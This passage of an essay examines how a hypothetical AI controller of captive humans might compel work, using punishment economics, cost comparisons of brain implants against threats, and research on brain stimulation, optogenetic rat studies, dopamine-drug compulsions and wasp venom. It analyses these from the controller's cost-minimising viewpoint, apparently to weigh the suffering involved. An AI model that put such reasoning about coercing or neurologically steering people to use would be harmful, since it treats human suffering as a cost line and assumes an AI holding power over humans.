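Coercion also gives workers a reason to avoid learning skills that mainly benefit their current employer, and even to sabotage equipment, because employers coerce productive workers harder. Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer this as another explanation of Fenoaltea's pattern, assuming that jobs requiring care depend more on such skills. A kept human who could repair a power station might therefore be better off hiding that skill.

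### Punishing the obedient

A small example shows how much pain a threat might require. Suppose that a task costs a worker 4 units of effort, meaning that doing it is as bad for the worker as 4 units of pain. The task fails with probability 0.2 if the worker tries and 0.8 if the worker shirks. The controller sees only whether it failed, and punishes every failure with P units of pain. A worker who tries can expect to lose 0.2P + 4, and one who shirks can expect to lose 0.8P. The threat deters shirking only if

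0.2P + 4 ≤ 0.8P

so 0.6P must be at least 4, and P must be at least 6.67. At that level, a worker who always obeys still fails a fifth of the time through bad luck. This worker suffers 0.2 × 6.67 = 1.33 units of pain per period on average, as well as the 4 units of effort. A controller with a thousand such workers would hurt about 200 of them in every period, and none of the 200 would have shirked.

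If the threat is effective, everyone is trying, so the controller can infer that every failure is an accident. But if it excused accidents, the workers would have no reason to try, so it has to hurt people it believes are innocent. Acemoglu and Wolitzky avoid this problem by assuming that the employer is committed to the announced punishment from the start.

The amount of pain depends heavily on how well the controller can tell whether someone is trying or shirking. In the table below, the task always takes 4 units of effort, and only the quality of the monitoring changes.

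| Chance of punishment if the worker tries | Chance of punishment if the worker shirks | Smallest punishment that works | Average pain of an obedient worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 6.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 4.44 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

A controller who monitors poorly needs a severe punishment and inflicts it often, while under perfect monitoring a threat of 4 units is enough and never has to be carried out. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that this is true of all standard models of this kind. Better surveillance could therefore remove most or even all of the pain that threats involve, without an electrode or a drug. An AI might well be able to provide that surveillance, particularly if superintelligent police are as cheap to run as the commenter on Soares's post thinks.

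The fear would remain, since the threat depends on it. The table does not include the harm this fear does. Perfect monitoring might reduce the fear, since workers would know that obedience kept them safe, but they could never rest unobserved. Real people also fall ill and misunderstand instructions. To avoid hurting them for it, the controller would have to know what each person could do that day and how hard they were trying.

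A controller could also use better surveillance to demand more work. With perfect monitoring and the old punishment of 6.67, it could enforce a task requiring up to 6.67 units of effort. At that limit, the worker would lose 6.67 units per period to effort alone, without ever being punished, compared with 5.33 units of effort and pain combined before. An observer who counted only punishments would wrongly conclude that the worker's life had improved.

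History also gives some reason to doubt that close supervision stops people from being hurt. Gang slavery in the American South involved much more supervision than the sharecropping that replaced it, yet Fenoaltea counted 125 page references under brutality and whipping in the index of one collection of slave testimony. Overseers could not see everything, and owners could whip people out of anger or to frighten others, motives an AI would not necessarily share.

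### When direct control would be cheaper

A controller that cared only about cost would choose direct control over threats if

installation cost ÷ years of use + upkeep + lost ability < monitoring + punishing + sabotage and injury

with everything after the division measured per year. Installation might mean surgery to implant a stimulator, or the work of finding a drug that suits a particular person. Upkeep includes replacing batteries, supplying doses and checking that the method still works. Lost ability is the value of the work that the person can no longer do, or does worse, because of the method, as a sedated worker might. On the other side, sabotage and injury include the work that the controller loses when a punished worker is hurt, as well as the equipment that an angry one breaks.

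Suppose, using invented numbers, that a worker produces goods worth 500 a year. Controlling the worker by threats costs 220 a year: 100 for monitoring, 20 for punishment, and 100 for sabotage and injury. An implant that costs 1,000, lasts ten years and needs 30 a year in upkeep costs 130 a year. The implant is therefore cheaper than threats only if it reduces the worker's output by less than 90 a year, or 18%. A 10% loss of output brings the implant's total cost to 180 a year, and a 30% loss brings it to 280, which is more than threats cost.

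With a more skilled worker, who produces 2,000 a year, the same 90 is only 4.5% of output, so an implant that dulled the mind even slightly could lose the controller more than it saved. But a skilled worker can also do more damage. If losses from sabotage and injury rose in proportion, from 100 to 400, the implant could reduce output by 390 a year, or almost 20%, before the controller was worse off. For an engineer, the comparison might depend on whether fear or the implant harmed their work more.

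Cheap surveillance favours threats. If an AI could monitor the original worker for 20 a year instead of 100, and so accurately that it never had to punish anyone, threats would cost 120 a year. The implant costs 130 even if it does not reduce the worker's ability, so the controller would not use it. But an AI might also make implants cheaper. Halving the installation cost would bring the implant down to 80 a year, which would make it cheaper than threats again if the worker lost less than 8% of output.

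Rewards belong in the comparison too, particularly for careful work. Historical employers often mixed them with force, but good food and free time cost a slave owner a noticeable share of what the slave produced. A rich AI might be able to provide them at almost no cost. Comforts and close observation could therefore get better repairs out of people than pain or implants, though a controller might keep a threat in reserve for anyone who refused.

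The inequality leaves out the worker's suffering, which affects the controller's choice only if it spoils the work, causes an injury or leads to sabotage. A controller might switch from threats of pain to implants because frightened people drop things. If the implants made people miserable but stopped them from dropping things, the controller would have no reason to switch back.

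## Steering behaviour by stimulating the brain

The simplest way to steer an animal through its brain is to train it with pulses of current instead of treats. James Olds and Peter Milner discovered by accident that this could work, at McGill University in Montreal in the early 1950s. They had planned to explore a part of the midbrain that controls sleep, Olds recalled in an account reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*. In one test, Olds let a rat with an electrode in its brain wander an open field and sent it brief pulses with a hand-held button. He noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last pulse, according to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *James Olds* (1999).

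In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever whose only effect was to stimulate certain parts of their brains. Some of Olds's rats pressed up to 5,000 times an hour and continued for 24 hours without rest, according to a textbook caption, Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

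The effect depended on where the electrode was. Another early experiment tested 76 points in rats' brains. The rats sought stimulation at 36 points and avoided it at 11, and the other 29 had no effect on their motivation. At Yale, José Delgado, Warren Roberts and Neal Miller had already stimulated the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, to make cats learn to escape. Roberts suspected that at some points the current was rewarding at first and became unpleasant as it continued. A controller could therefore use electrodes to punish as easily as to reward, so replacing whips with electrodes would not necessarily end the use of pain.

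### Remote-controlled rats

In *Rat navigation guided by remote control*, Talwar, Xu and Hawley (2002) used rewarding stimulation to steer rats. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work, and according to Science News' *Rescue Rat*, the team hoped such rats might eventually search collapsed buildings. Each of the five rats wore a backpack stimulator that a person could operate from up to 500 metres away. Some electrodes reached the brain areas that process touch from the whiskers, and another reached the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that carries reward signals.

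As a rat approached a turning in a maze, the operator sent a pulse to one of the whisker areas, imitating a touch on one side of the face. If the rat turned towards that side, it received a pulse to the reward tract, and so it learned to follow the simulated touch. The operator also used reward pulses to keep it moving forwards.

After training on a figure-eight course, the rats followed the same cues in the open, through pipes and over concrete rubble. Scientific American's *Researchers Guide Rats by Remote Control* reports that they even entered brightly lit open spaces, which rats instinctively avoid. But no amount of reward stimulation could make a rat jump from a dangerous height. "They're not zombies, they work with their instincts," Talwar said in a news story carried by innovations report. He added that without their backpacks, they were just like other rats.

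The refusal to jump suggests that the rats were still weighing the reward against the danger, so the stimulation worked more like a bribe than like direct control of their movements. A person with the same electrodes might also turn the reward down if the risk or harm was great enough. For a controller, though, stimulation would be a better bribe than food or money in two ways, because each pulse costs almost nothing and Olds's rats did not seem to get their fill.

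Some later researchers have steered animals without rewards. In 2024, one team steered rats by stimulating the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that can make animals freeze or flee when stimulated. Another team steered pigeons through what their paper's title calls "fear emotion". Neither method injures the body, but if the pigeons really feel afraid, the steering works by making them suffer.

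### Patients who held the switch

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began putting electrodes deep in people's brains in 1950. In a 2000 history of the programme, the psychologist Alan Baumeister counted close to 100 patients over three decades. The first had schizophrenia, and Heath later included people with conditions such as epilepsy and chronic pain.

In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath described two men who could stimulate several sites in their own brains by pressing buttons. One of them, who had narcolepsy, preferred the button for the septal area, where Olds and Milner had also placed electrodes. He said it felt good, like building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one, and sometimes pressed the button frantically trying to. The other man, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button that made him irritable. It also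 made him feel that he was about to remember something, and he kept pressing it to try to recall the memory.

Heath and Charles Moan tried to change the sexual orientation of Heath's most notorious patient, a 24-year-old gay man known as B-19. They stimulated the man's septal area over a series of sessions, then arranged for a prostitute to have sex with him while they recorded his brain activity. When they let him stimulate himself, he pressed the button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when they disconnected him.

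This work had serious ethical failings. Many of the early patients were too ill to give meaningful consent to an operation that could injure or kill them. Heath had little evidence that it would help, and without proper comparison groups he could not find out whether it had. Baumeister concluded that the early experiments lacked adequate scientific and clinical justification even by the standards of the time. In B-19's case, the doctors used brain surgery to change something that was not an illness. These failings also weaken the evidence, because the patients were dependent on Heath when he asked them how they felt.

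Russell Portenoy and colleagues reported a better-documented case in 1986. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. The stimulation also gave her erotic sensations. At worst, she used it all day, neglecting her family and hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. She sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the device, but soon demanded it back.

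How often these patients pressed the switch did not reliably show how much they enjoyed it. B-19 reportedly felt euphoric, the man with narcolepsy was frustrated, and the woman wanted to stop. A controller could instead keep the switch and make such people work for each pulse, and it might get a great deal of work from them even if they hated the arrangement.

### Mood, identity and loss of control

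Surgeons have since given implants to more than 100,000 people with Parkinson's disease, according to Breindl's *Deep brain stimulation from the shallows*. The treatment, deep brain stimulation, sends pulses through electrodes to relieve symptoms such as tremor. It sometimes changes people in ways they notice, though it isn't meant to steer anyone. In a study of 17 patients described in Sentient's *Neurotech Company Says Its Brain Chips Could Make Cows Produce More Milk*, some felt estranged from themselves or no longer in control, and one developed mania. Others felt that the treatment had restored their identity. Amanda Merner, a researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, told Sentient that many reports had sensationalised findings from small groups. Her own study of personality change in such patients found that they regained movement and traits they thought of as part of themselves.

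In a Dutch case that Albert Leentjens and colleagues published in 2004, a 62-year-old man could move when his brain stimulator was on, but he was manic, ran up large debts and could not judge his own situation. When it was off, he could think clearly but was confined to bed. His doctors asked him to decide while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

Stimulation can also produce happiness that patients recognise as happiness. In 2012, Matthis Synofzik and colleagues described a German man whose doctors were adjusting an implant for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. As they turned it up, he felt happier, until he found the feeling overwhelming. Later he asked for a little more stimulation than his treatment required, and the doctors refused. An AI whose goal was to make him happy, like the one in Bostrom's story about the sponsor, would presumably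 have agreed.

### Devices that respond to mood

In November 2026, a team at Zhejiang University in China unveiled DeepAxtiv, a closed-loop implant that reacts to signs of depression in the patient's brain activity. All six patients in its trial had failed to improve on at least two antidepressants. The team says all six responded to the implant within one to eight weeks and five went into remission, according to Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026). For comparison, the team cites international averages of 54% response and 41% remission for deep brain stimulation in depression, with effects usually taking one to two years.

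The trial had no control group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the current. The most informative evidence comes from one patient, a 30-year-old woman who had been depressed for about eight years. Her symptoms changed markedly when the doctors switched the device off and eased when they switched it back on, although she may have known whether it was on. Coucke-Haddad (2025), in *Grâce à cette technique de stimulation du cerveau*, reported a similar case from America, a 44-year-old man who felt joy again after decades of severe depression.

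If a device can detect and correct low mood, a controller might use one to keep a captive's mood steady without supervision. But a device that tracked signs of depression might miss boredom or fear, and one built to detect resistance could leave misery untreated.

Focused ultrasound might eventually remove the need for surgery. It sends sound waves through the skull that meet at a small target deep in the brain. Eleanor Martin and colleagues (2025) used a helmet with 256 sound sources to change activity in the visual system of seven volunteers. The same year, David Attali and colleagues used ultrasound on five people with treatment-resistant depression. Their symptoms fell by about 60% on average in five days, but the study had no comparison group. Neither team steered anyone's behaviour, and for now the person has to keep still under bulky equipment.

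### Neiry's cows and pigeons

In September 2025 the Russian company Neiry said it had put electrodes into the brains of five dairy cows to improve their appetite and increase their milk yield. According to the company's account, carried by www1.ru (2025), all five survived and stayed conscious and comfortable during operations of about 30 minutes. Nobody outside the company has verified these claims. T-invariant's *PUSIN for Putin* (2026), a critical investigation by an independent outlet covering Russian science, found that Neiry's founder, Alexander Panov, had put the increase in milk at 15%, while the company told investors it was up to 30%.

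Panov says a dairy farm asked for a button that would make a cow start eating. Such a button is at least plausible, because Miller's group at Yale made animals eat by stimulating the hypothalamus. Their animals would also work to get food when none was there, so the current seemed to create something like hunger. If Neiry's implant does the same, the cow may spend more of its life feeling hungry, and measuring milk yield would not detect this.

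In November 2025 Neiry announced that it could also steer pigeons. The company said that the stimulation makes the bird itself "want" to fly in the chosen direction, and that any animal becomes controllable after the operation without training. According to Meduza's *Russian neurotechnology company says it can steer pigeon flocks* (2025), Neiry said it aimed for every bird to survive but did not say how many did. A year later the company reported more than 100 flights outside the laboratory, according to Vedomosti's *Голуби-биодроны совершили более 100 вылетов за пределами лаборатории* (2026). Geekweek's *Elektrody w mózgu, kamera na grzbiecie. Tak Rosjanie tworzą gołębie-drony* reports that the company has also begun taking orders for aerial photography, and that Panov claims the birds now take off, climb and land on command.

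Some of this is believable, because Chinese researchers had already made pigeons take off, hover, turn and fly forwards on command, according to T-invariant's *Doves of the "Russkiy Mir"* (2026). But T-invariant found no scientific paper explaining how Neiry's system works, and the company's early test video showed birds only turning left or right, in flight that looked unnatural. Chinese scientists have also steered bees, according to Statement's *Flying cyborgs?*, but these projects have produced demonstrations rather than animals that work dependably.

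According to Vedomosti's *В мозг пациенту с депрессией установили имплант* (2026), Neiry says it has also given a human patient Russia's first deep brain implant for treatment-resistant depression. After 2030 it intends to develop ways of managing "fear, happiness levels, and motivation". Panov talks of selling a "happiness subscription", modelled on his arrangement for cows, in which the implant stops working when the farm stops paying. He has also mused on Telegram about "reprogramming" millions of Ukrainians to fit Russian culture, which he thinks would be much cheaper than raising new people. Neiry has shown no way of doing this, but a controller might reason about cost in the same way.

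### What limits the method

A controller would first have to implant the electrodes safely. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviews implants that read from the brain, some of which also stimulate it, and lists neurological injuries, wound problems and changes in the devices. The groups of patients are small and sometimes overlap, and long-term follow-up is incomplete, so nobody can yet reliably estimate the risk over decades. A controller with thousands of captives might accept losses that no hospital would, but it would also lose the labour of every captive it injured.

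Even after a successful operation, somebody has to keep checking and adjusting the stimulation settings. Electrodes degrade, scar tissue forms around them, and the brain adapts, so a setting that works this year may later have a weaker or different effect. An AI could probably automate much of the checking and adjusting, and devices such as DeepAxtiv already automate some of it.

The same neurons also do different jobs in different people, according to the neurobiologist Timothy Buschman, whom T-invariant cites. He says that scientists can identify the region to target but not which neuron is responsible for an action. In the case the Zhejiang team described in detail, doctors temporarily placed electrodes in nine regions on each side of the brain to find a target, and implanted the long-term stimulator about two months later. Any estimate of an implant's cost to a controller has to include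 repeating this search for each person.

Stimulation draws on behaviour the animal already has, which is its most important limit for skilled work. Talwar's rats knew how to climb, and a cow knows how to eat, but a person could not learn from a pulse which valve in a power station had failed. A controller might use reward pulses to keep an engineer at the task, but the engineer would still have to do the thinking, and a strong urge for the next pulse could interfere with it.

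Finally, the person comes to depend on whoever maintains the device. T-invariant describes a woman with epilepsy who received an implant from NeuroVista in 2010. It warned her of seizures in time for her to take medication, and she felt more in control of herself. About two years later, the company ran out of money and had the implants removed. Her seizures returned, along with disorientation and anxiety. The BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026), a set of recommendations led by implant trial participants, includes care after a trial ends among its 13 areas, but kept humans would have no such coalition to negotiate for them.

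### What being steered feels like

Adam Shriver, an agricultural ethicist, told Sentient that a cow with an implant might feel an outside force controlling it, which would presumably be stressful, or might be tricked into thinking it was making the decision itself. Neiry assumes the second possibility when it says its pigeons "want" to turn, but it can't know this from watching them turn.

Some patients have felt that a movement caused by brain stimulation was imposed on them, while others have taken it as their own. When the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the part of the brain that drives movement, patients whose hands moved told him that he had done it, not them. In *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969), Delgado described a patient who turned his head and looked around whenever Delgado stimulated one site. The man treated the movement as his own and, when asked, gave ordinary reasons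 for it, such as looking for his slippers.

Michel Desmurget and colleagues (2009) separated the wish to move from movement in seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. Stimulating the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave them a strong desire to move a limb or their lips. With stronger stimulation, they believed that they had moved, although their muscles had shown no activity. Stimulating an area further forward made them move, but they denied having moved.

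If these findings carry over to longer and more complicated actions, how it feels to be steered would depend on where the electrode was. Someone whose arm rose against their will might be terrified, while someone made to want to raise it might notice nothing wrong. A controller that cared about obedience would probably prefer to create the wish, since people are less likely to fight a wish that seems to be their own. But a person could feel no conflict about a movement without enjoying it, and a person steered by fear would also have a strong wish to move.

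Animals cannot describe how stimulation feels, but researchers can let them choose it or avoid it. They can pair stimulation with one side of a cage and see which side the animal prefers, or provide a lever that turns the current off. Olds's first observation was a test of this kind, since his rat could have stayed away. Steering a pigeon reveals much less about what the bird prefers, because the current determines where it goes. Choice tests can also mislead. Portenoy's patient used her device constantly, and in a rat the same behaviour would have looked like a clear preference for the stimulation.

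People can be asked directly, but the stimulation may affect their answers. The Dutch doctors therefore asked their patient while the current was off. This was possible because he could think clearly without it and they were willing to accept whichever answer he gave.

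## Changing what a person or animal wants

Choice tests can also mislead researchers because scientists can make an animal seek out something that hurts it, as psychologists at the University of Michigan have done with rats. One of them, Kent Berridge, helped develop the theory that addiction increases wanting without increasing liking, and the rat experiments are an extreme test of whether an animal can want something it does not like.

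### Rats that returned to an electrified rod

Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, studied the central amygdala, a small region deep in the brain involved in both fear and the pursuit of rewards. They used optogenetics, which activates brain cells with light. A virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into the cells, and laser light from an implanted optical fibre then makes them fire. Control rats had the same surgery and laser light, but their virus lacked the gene, so the light did not make their cells fire.

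The team showed that it could choose which reward a rat pursued. Rats could poke their noses into one hole for sugar or another for intravenous cocaine, and control rats chose each about equally often. When the laser came on with one of the rewards, rats chose that reward about 87% of the time by the fourth day, whether it was sugar or cocaine. The researchers call the rats that came to ignore cocaine "sucrose addicts" and those that came to ignore sugar "cocaine addicts".

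In another experiment, a metal rod stuck out from the wall of a chamber. It took up little space, and the rats were free to stay away from it. The laser came on whenever a rat came within 2 centimetres of the rod, and touching the rod gave the rat a shock. Control rats touched it once or twice and then kept as far away as they could. Most also kicked bedding towards it, a defence rats use against predators.

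The stimulated rats took about five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched at each shock as the controls did, but usually came back within seconds or minutes. About two-thirds also nibbled or chewed the rod, so some of the shocks landed on their mouths and teeth. When the researchers put a large block in the way, all five of the stimulated rats they tested climbed over it to reach the rod, about five times in 15 minutes.

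The central amygdala contains several types of neuron. To find the type responsible, Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, used a laser to excite all the types together in one group of rats and a single type in each of three other groups. Rats took about 14 shocks per session when the laser excited all types, and about the same number when it excited only neurons with D1 receptors, which respond to dopamine. Control rats took 1.75. The difference might have been larger without a safety rule that ended a session after 20 shocks. Rats avoided the rod when the laser excited only neurons with D2 receptors, which also respond to dopamine, or only neurons that release CRF, a stress-related messenger, but these groups were small.

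This time, too, the rats worked to get to the rod. Experimenters lifted them back over a barrier after each shock, and in 20 minutes the all-neuron group made about 12 crossings that ended in a shock and the D1 group about ten. Control rats made between one and two.

On the fourth day, the researchers left the laser off but kept the rod electrified. Contacts in the D1 group fell below 15% of their former level and were no longer distinguishable from those of the controls. Contacts in the all-neuron group fell to about 22%. When the laser came back on the next day, both groups returned to the rod and took about 11 shocks each.

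### Why they went back

Nguyen and Berridge tested whether the rats put up with the shocks because they enjoyed the laser stimulation. They let the rats earn the laser by itself, with no rod and no shocks. Eleven rats from the two groups that had sought out the rod never worked for the laser, but these same rats had taken about 14 shocks per session when the rod was there. Talwar's remote-controlled rats, by contrast, did work for reward stimulation, though they refused to make a dangerous jump for any amount of it.

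Two other results count against this explanation. The laser came on when a rat was within 2 centimetres of the rod, so a rat could have had the stimulation without pain by sitting close and not touching the rod. None did. The researchers also gave rats a dummy rod that triggered the laser but never gave a shock. A rat that wanted only the stimulation should have preferred the dummy, but the stimulated rats touched it no more often than controls did. The shocks seem to have made the real rod more attractive.

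But eleven rats is a small number. The rats that did work for the laser took about 17 shocks per session, and in the D1 group they crossed the barrier about twice as often as those that did not. Neither difference was statistically significant, but only four rats in the D1 group did not work for the laser, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Nguyen and Berridge accept that enjoyment of the stimulation may have added to the attraction for some rats, but it can't be the whole explanation.

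They think the stimulation gave the rod incentive salience, the pull that the brain gives to a reward or to something that signals one, which makes an animal notice it, approach it and work for it. Food has this pull for a hungry rat, and so does a lever that has often come with food. These researchers call this pull "wanting", and an object can have it without giving any pleasure.

The researchers suggest that amygdala stimulation makes an object strongly attractive only if it arrives while the object is activating the animal's motivational circuits. For that to happen, the object must already matter to the animal emotionally, whether it is pleasant or moderately unpleasant. A dummy rod matters very little to a rat, so the stimulation has no such activity to strengthen. This is only a possible explanation, which the researchers worked out after seeing the puzzling results with the dummy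 rod.

Other behaviour fits it better. Rats often chew metal objects that signal sugar or cocaine, and these rats chewed the rod. When the rod was absent, they also worked to hear a sound that had accompanied it and preferred a place that smelled like it. After their last session, the rats that had sought the rod had raised activity in brain regions usually involved in pursuing rewards. Warlow's control rats, which had avoided the rod, instead had raised activity in regions involved in fear and pain.

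The rats may have wanted the rod without "wanting to be hurt", as Warlow and colleagues put it. They sniffed closely around it and sometimes held back a paw for a moment, as if to avoid a shock, before touching it anyway.

Stimulating the amygdala can change only some of an animal's choices. In *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption*, Fraser, Kim and colleagues (2024) offered rats two bottles and stimulated the central amygdala while they drank from one. When both bottles held the same drink, the rats drank more from the one paired with stimulation. Stimulation could also reverse a mild preference between two sweet drinks, but it did not reliably get rats to drink more alcohol when sugar was also available. It mostly increased how often the rats started drinking and had less effect on how many licks they took each time, which researchers use as a sign of how good a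 drink tastes. This also suggests that stimulation increases wanting without increasing liking.

The same stimulation can make fear worse. Warlow's team put rats in a chamber where a tone warned of an inescapable shock through the floor. The rats froze for longer at the tone if the laser was on, and they later avoided a smell from that chamber, although control rats did not. The researchers suggest that the stimulation increased fear here because the shocks were stronger, could not be avoided and did not come from one place. Captivity is also inescapable, so a controller using this method on frightened people might deepen their fear instead of making them eager.

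### What the flinching shows

A flinch is weak evidence of felt pain, since the spinal cord can produce one without the brain. The central amygdala can increase or reduce pain. Warlow and colleagues acknowledge that a few of the rats that chewed the rod most may have had some pain relief in the mouth.

The day without the laser provides better evidence that the shocks hurt. Almost as soon as the stimulation stopped, the rats began to avoid the rod, and some of Warlow's started kicking bedding at it for the first time. They had apparently learned that the rod was unpleasant while they were still going back to it. A painkiller would also probably have weakened the fear of the floor shocks, but that fear was stronger. The shocks probably did hurt, but neither study measured how much the rats minded them, so the stimulation might have dulled the unpleasantness without removing it.

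People sometimes seek out pain even when nobody is stimulating their brains. Nguyen and Berridge cite an experiment in which volunteers felt a sample electric shock and said they would pay to avoid another. The researchers then left them alone for 15 minutes with nothing to do except press a button that gave the shock. Several pressed it once or twice, and one pressed it 190 times. Boredom was presumably part of the reason, and kept humans might be bored much of the time.

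It is also hard to know whether a rat finds the wanting itself unpleasant, because a rat can't describe its urges as a person can. In *Corticotropin releasing factor (CRF) systems*, Baumgartner, Granillo and colleagues (2022) stimulated neurons that release CRF in the central amygdala or in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuitry. The rats put in up to twice as much effort for cocaine, and most also worked for the stimulation alone. The team concluded that the stimulation had increased the rats' motivation without causing distress. That is plausible, but the case of Portenoy's patient showed that working for stimulation does not prove that it feels good.

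### Gambling, shopping and sex on dopamine drugs

Parkinson's disease destroys cells that make dopamine, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that activate the same receptors as dopamine. Some patients then start to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively. This unintended side effect is the best evidence of what happens when a drug changes what people want.

Estimates of how common these compulsions are depend on what researchers count and how long they follow patients. The German Society of Neurology's guideline, *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, reports that 14% of patients had at least one in the largest survey, which covered more than 3,000 people. It also cites a French study in which 46% of patients on dopamine agonists developed one within five years. ICARUS, one of the largest studies to follow patients over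 time, found them in 26.5% to 29.3% of patients at any one point, according to *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease*. A European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, found them in about 45%, but it also counted excessive hobbies and overuse of Parkinson's drugs. Of the patients in that survey, 15.1% shopped compulsively, 11.7% were hypersexual and 4.2% gambled.

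Parkinson's disease itself damages the dopamine system, so it might be to blame instead of the drugs. The Spanish study *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* found such a disorder in 12.7% of 613 patients and 1.6% of people without Parkinson's. This comparison can't separate the disease from its treatment, but the risk also rose with the dose of dopamine agonist. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found compulsions in 15.4% of patients who took these drugs and 6.9% of those who did not. *Increased prevalence of impulse control disorder symptoms in endocrine diseases* (Beccuti, Guaraldi and colleagues, 2020) found them more often than usual in people who took dopamine agonists for hormonal disorders. But most patients who take the drugs do not have a compulsion at any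 given time, so a controller that relied on the drugs would get unpredictable results.

For *A qualitative study exploring the clinical phenomenology and impact of hypersexuality*, Tayim, Panicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed nine patients whose sexual urges had grown after they developed Parkinson's. One said he was "interested in things that I was never interested in before", including nudist clubs and massage parlours. He said "I had to fight with myself" before he went into a massage parlour. Another stayed at home because he was always thinking about sex. A third spent up to six hours a day in bath houses. Sadness, loneliness and anger seemed to set off some episodes.

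The man who fought with himself saw his urge as something to resist, like an addict who hopes to quit. Other patients do not realise that anything has acted on them. For *Recognition, management, and patient perspectives of impulsive-compulsive disorders in Parkinson's disease*, Wolfschlag, Cedergren Weber and colleagues (2025) sent questionnaires to Swedish patients who had reported compulsions. Of the 43 whose answers the team analysed, 56% had noticed themselves that their behaviour might be connected with their treatment. Only 49% had told the staff who treated them, and staff had asked only 14%. Doctors were also slow to notice the connection. They had prescribed the newer dopamine agonists for several years before anyone published it in 2006, according to *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease*.

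Most of the Swedish patients rated the effect on their mental health as mild and on their close relationships as mild to moderate, though a few rated it very high. Around a third reported depression or anxiety, but both are common in Parkinson's anyway. Only 62 of the 170 people who received the questionnaire replied, and those with the most embarrassing problems may have been the least willing to answer.

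Some of the compulsions look like work. Among Tayim's nine patients, some tidied constantly, rearranged the lounge, repaired anything that needed fixing or redid jobs that did not need doing. But a person who feels driven to fix things won't necessarily fix what a controller wants repaired. The drug also doesn't determine what the patient will pursue, since the same kind of drug makes one person gamble and another clean the house. Warlow's team, by contrast, could choose a rat's target by timing the laser.

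### The cockroach that does not run

A controller that only wanted people to stay put might instead remove their motivation to leave. The jewel wasp does something like this to cockroaches. *A Wasp Manipulates Neuronal Activity in the Sub-Esophageal Ganglion* (Gal and Libersat, 2010) describes how the wasp stings a cockroach first in the thorax, briefly paralysing its front legs, and then in the head, injecting venom directly into the brain. The cockroach grooms itself for about half an hour. For the next three to seven days, it can walk but hardly ever starts to.

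The wasp takes hold of one of the cockroach's antennae and leads it to a nest, and the cockroach follows like "a submissive dog on a leash". The wasp lays an egg on the cockroach and seals the nest. About two days later the larva hatches and starts to feed on the living cockroach, which does not fight or try to get out.

*Parasitoid wasp venom re-programs host behavior* reports that stung cockroaches can still fly, swim and turn themselves over if they land on their backs, so the venom does not cause general paralysis. But in a 30-minute test by Gal and Libersat, stung cockroaches walked for only about six seconds, while cockroaches injected with salt water walked for seven minutes. When touched on the abdomen, the stung ones ran less than a centimetre and the others ran about 27 centimetres. The researchers caused a similar loss of walking by injecting a local anaesthetic into one cluster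 of nerve cells in the head, and the effect wore off within an hour.

The stung cockroach may be calm because it no longer registers injury. In *Suppression of host nocifensive behavior by parasitoid wasp venom*, Rana, Emanuel and colleagues (2022) cut cockroaches on the abdomen. Those without venom ran for about 11 seconds, while stung ones moved for less than a third of a second. The nerve cells that carry injury signals to the brain responded normally in stung cockroaches. But in the brain region that starts walking, venom injections shortened the response to a burning laser pulse from about one second to half a second. The researchers suspect that part of the venom acts like an opioid.

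The venom may therefore reduce whatever the cockroach feels as well as its drive to escape. The case shows that an animal can have the strength and coordination to leave while something eats it, and still stay. It can't show that suffering continues in a docile animal, because nobody knows whether cockroaches feel pain. A person in a similar state would be easy to keep, but nobody could tell from their stillness whether they were terrified or felt nothing.

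### Using redirected wants

The dummy rod result is discouraging for a controller that wanted skilled work. To someone with no interest in pumps, a broken pump is probably more like the dummy rod than like sugar, so stimulation might not make it attractive. The controller could attach a reward to the repair, such as food, and amplify the person's desire for that. If people responded as the rats did, the controller could also attach a moderate pain, which would help draw them to the work. Nobody has shown that amygdala stimulation has this effect in people. Even if it did, a strong fascination with a pump would not help anyone find the fault.

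The new want might also be hard to maintain. In the rats it depended almost entirely on the laser, so a power failure could leave a controller with workers who suddenly avoided the work. Compulsions in people may last longer. They generally improve when doctors reduce or stop the dopamine agonist, but Tayim's team recorded all nine of its patients as still hypersexual, even though six had reduced or stopped the suspected drug. Most were still taking other drugs that affect dopamine. The effect of a wasp's sting lasts for days without a second dose, as long as the larva needs. Some aftereffects may last longer. *Behavioral recovery profiling of cockroaches stung by the venomous wasp Ampulex compressa* (Borbor, Nordio and Libersat, 2025) found that cockroaches still responded abnormally to a second sting a month after the first. How the venom removes the drive to walk remains unclear.

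If a controller did manage to redirect what people wanted, it could learn little about how they felt from watching them work. They might arrive early, climb over obstacles to get to their posts and come back after every injury, as the rats did, even if each injury hurt as much as before. The controller could learn more by switching the stimulation off, seeing whether they still went to work, and asking them what the work had been like. But it would lose output while it did this, so if it cared only about output, it would have little reason to try.

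## Control by sedation and by drug dependence

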